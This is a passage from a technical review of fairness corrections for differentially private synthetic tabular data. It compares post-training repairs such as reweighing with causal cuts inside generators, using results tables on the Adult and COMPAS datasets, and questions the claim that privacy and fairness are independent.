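With β = 0.05 and B's 50 positive cases, the limit is 18 points at ε = 5. At ε = 1 it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. With 500 positive cases, the limit at ε = 1 is 8.5 points. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits, because at ε = 1 the noise in each count averages only 2 people. But the formula shows that the combination of group and outcome with the fewest people determines how well the repair works.

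Repairing a model after training also requires the user to know each person's group when making a decision, which the law may forbid. Jagielski and colleagues note that US law prevents lenders from using race to develop or run a consumer credit model. This seems to rule out reweighing by race too, even though a reweighed classifier does not use an applicant's race. They also designed a private method that corrects the classifier during training and does not need the group at decision time. Its theoretical trade-off between accuracy, fairness and privacy is worse than that of repair after training, because each extra round of training requires more noise. These limits strengthen the case for correcting the table, if the law lets its owner use race.

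### How far a correction in the table reaches

When they introduced *DECAF*, Van Breugel and colleagues argued that if the owner removes the bias before releasing the table, any model trained on it will satisfy the chosen fairness requirement. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock add that users can drop or alter a repair to a classifier. They describe a cut inside the generator as the only correction that stays with the table when it is shared.

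The difference is smaller than that, because the owner could also apply reweighing to the finished synthetic table, use the weights to draw a new one and publish it. By the post-processing rule, this would use no further privacy budget. The correction would reach everyone who uses the published table just as well, although the reweighed table would still contain other columns that reveal the group.

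Liu and colleagues tested corrections to finished tables on their three education datasets, applying four repairs, including reweighing and deleting the group column, to the output of five generators. The repairs often improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. The largest gain was 21.5%, for CTGAN on data about law students. But CTGAN had started with the lowest fairness score on that dataset, and the gain raised it from 0.75 to 0.91, which DECAF's table had reached without a repair. No repair was best for every generator, and some made fairness slightly worse.

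Results from health data were less encouraging. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) describes a cardiovascular dataset that was almost fair by gender, while its synthetic version was not. Repairs usually improved fairness, but the paper concludes that the synthetic data were still not useful.

Theory also limits what an owner can promise. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no transformed version of the data can guarantee fair classifiers for every task. Even demographic parity can fail if a model is later used on a population that differs from the original data. To guarantee equalised odds, the owner has to know which outcome users will predict. This supports the warning by Hyrup and colleagues about unplanned uses of a public table.

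*Fair Representation* (2021) is more hopeful, showing that a suitable transformation can approximately guarantee seven kinds of group fairness, even when users try to discriminate, for tasks that the transformed data can still help predict. But such guarantees assume that the model is given only transformed records. A lender who trains a model on a synthetic table will apply it to real applicants' untransformed records. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that users with stronger models than the data owner's may be able to recover the group from supposedly neutral data.

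The owner also does not know which cut-off users will choose. A correction might equalise approval rates when lenders approve everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, but leave a gap when they require 70%. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) presents a method that aims for equal rates at every cut-off. Both it and *Beyond Privacy* (2023) warn that a table with equal rates does not necessarily lead to fair predictions. The scrambled table in the FairGAN tests had this fault. Any correction to a table therefore needs testing on real people's records.

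### Causal cuts in ten generators

Golob and colleagues tested on records of real people, using the Adult and COMPAS datasets. They applied the three causal rules from DECAF (unawareness, conditional fairness and demographic parity) to ten generators: three marginals-based ones, four causal GANs, two causal diffusion models and a causal version of TabPFN. Six of the ten offer differential privacy, and the team ran these at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000. The experiment used three lists of protected and admissible columns for each dataset and five seeds, for a total of 2,640 runs.

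The table shows how the conditional and parity cuts affected a classifier trained on the synthetic data. Each cell gives the results with no cut, the conditional cut and the parity cut. Gaps are in percentage points, and private generators ran at ε = 10. The table excludes runs in which the uncut synthetic data gave an AUC of 0.6 or less.

| Family | Parity gap, Adult | AUC, Adult | Parity gap, COMPAS | AUC, COMPAS |
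|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 21.0 → 12.5 → 10.3 | 0.794 → 0.737 → 0.640 | 23.4 → 17.8 → 16.8 | 0.662 → 0.644 → 0.626 |
| Causal GAN | 16.4 → 3.6 → 1.8 | 0.770 → 0.612 → 0.535 | 25.4 → 21.9 → 16.0 | 0.653 → 0.620 → 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion | 15.9 → 3.9 → 2.5 | 0.805 → 0.622 → 0.493 | 21.8 → 15.9 → 13.7 | 0.647 → 0.601 → 0.515 |
| Causal TabPFN | 20.0 → 8.1 → 5.6 | 0.846 → 0.655 → 0.489 | 33.8 → 22.5 → 10.4 | 0.693 → 0.633 → 0.536 |

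The cuts reduced the gap in every family, so the reduction does not depend on DECAF's own GAN. On COMPAS, unawareness closed between 4 and 11 points of the gap, more than it did on Adult. But the smallest gaps usually came with poor classifiers. After the parity cut on Adult, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54 in three of the four families, which is close to guessing. Only data from the marginals-based generators still produced a clearly useful classifier, and a gap of 10 points remained.

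One of the private GANs failed much more often, giving everyone in the synthetic table the same outcome in 168 of its 360 runs (47%). Such a table has no parity gap, so the failure would look like a success by that measure alone. Replacing part of the GAN with CTGAN's way of representing columns reduced the failures to one in 360, and using diffusion instead eliminated them. Golob and colleagues conclude that the failures came from adding privacy noise to that GAN's discriminator, not from combining privacy with causal graphs.

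In 15 pairs of runs on Adult, the marginals-based generators' private graphs had no direct link between the protected group and the outcome, so the unawareness cut had nothing to remove. Some other Adult runs must have had this link, because the graphs across all the Adult runs needed an average of 0.58 cuts to satisfy unawareness.

Such an omission can distort a small group's statistics, just as PreFair's deliberate omission raised B's rate from 10% to 16.8% in the earlier example. An owner who wanted an accurate copy would then unintentionally get a partly corrected one.

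### The two approaches in the same test

Golob and colleagues also ran their cuts in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, using the same data splits, MST as the generator and one type of classifier. The table shows the parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| Correction | Adult, ε = 1 | Adult, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
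| Reweighing | 8.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 4.7 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Reject option | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Equalised odds | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 4.9 | 4.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 |
| Conditional cut in the generator | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Parity cut in the generator | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

Golob and colleagues report that the parity cut wins on Adult at ε = 10 and that equalised odds wins on COMPAS. The COMPAS result is more convincing, because equalised odds leaves a much smaller gap there at both budgets. On Adult, the two methods are within a point of each other, and equalised odds is slightly ahead at ε = 1. Reweighing widened the gap in three of the four columns, which is inconsistent with its good results with AIM.

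This comparison is weak evidence for either approach because the classifiers were barely useful. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right for 76% of people in Adult and 53% in COMPAS. Nearly every method's accuracy was within a point of that, and learned fair representations fell below it. Such weak classifiers may also explain why the gap on Adult was only about 7 points without any correction. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found MST's output too poor for repairs to work well. A comparison using AIM would be more informative, but AIM was not one of the ten generators.

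COMPAS is a weak test for another reason. Cruz and Hardt avoided it because other researchers had found serious problems in how the data were collected, including columns that reveal the outcome.

An owner can sometimes release both an accurate table and a corrected one. One trained DECAF model can supply both. With a marginals-based generator, the owner can measure the marginals once and fit two distributions, one of which ignores the measurements that capture the unfair link. The original privacy budget covers both tables under the post-processing rule. The accurate table would suit researchers, auditors and users who can repair their own models, and the corrected table would suit people who want to train a model for the named outcome without further work. The corrected table would be somewhat less accurate than if the owner had used the whole budget for it, and a careless user could still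 choose the wrong table.

### Whether privacy and fairness are independent

Golob and colleagues conclude that privacy and fairness are nearly independent. At every privacy budget they tried, the average gap across the six private generators was between 9 and 13 points after the conditional cut and between 8 and 12 after the parity cut. If this held generally, an owner could choose a strict privacy budget without weakening the correction.

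Their own label-scrambling test gives a reason for doubt. In a larger study of 11 datasets, they randomly scrambled the outcomes in uncut tables until the classifier lost as much AUC as it would have from a cut, then checked how much of the gap disappeared.

| Generator | Share of the parity cut's effect | Share of the conditional cut's effect |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 98% | 82% |
| Diffusion | 96% | 75% |

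Scrambling outcomes does not target any group, yet it closed nearly as much of the gap as the parity cut did. The conditional cut closed somewhat more than scrambling. With these two generators, most of the apparent gain in fairness could come from making the classifier worse at predicting anything. Golob and colleagues do not report this comparison for marginals-based generators, where the cuts reduce AUC less and may be more selective.

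Once a cut has removed most of the useful signal, the classifier will treat the groups similarly whether ε is 1 or 1,000. The gap can therefore stay constant even if privacy noise has badly distorted one group's records.

In the shared benchmark, the gap on COMPAS grew with ε. After the parity cut, it was 6.7 points at ε = 1 and 14.8 at ε = 10. Without any correction, it rose from 10.9 to 19.0. More noise seems to have produced a smaller gap, probably because the classifier learned less. With five seeds, chance may explain part of the difference. An average over six generators can easily hide such a pattern.

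Golob and colleagues say they did not observe the usual tendency of privacy noise to harm small groups most. But a small parity gap is not evidence that a group's statistics are accurate, as the equalised table showed.

The fidelity results are too coarse to show whether a small group's statistics survived either cut. The conditional cut changed the average two-way TVD by only 0.001 and the parity cut by 0.003, and Golob and colleagues conclude that the tables were essentially as faithful as before. But both figures are averages over the whole table. As shown earlier, tripling B's positive rate could add as little as 0.0002 to such an average, so a change of 0.003 could occur alongside serious errors in a small group. Detecting them would require computing the TVD within each group, before and after the cut, at each privacy budget.
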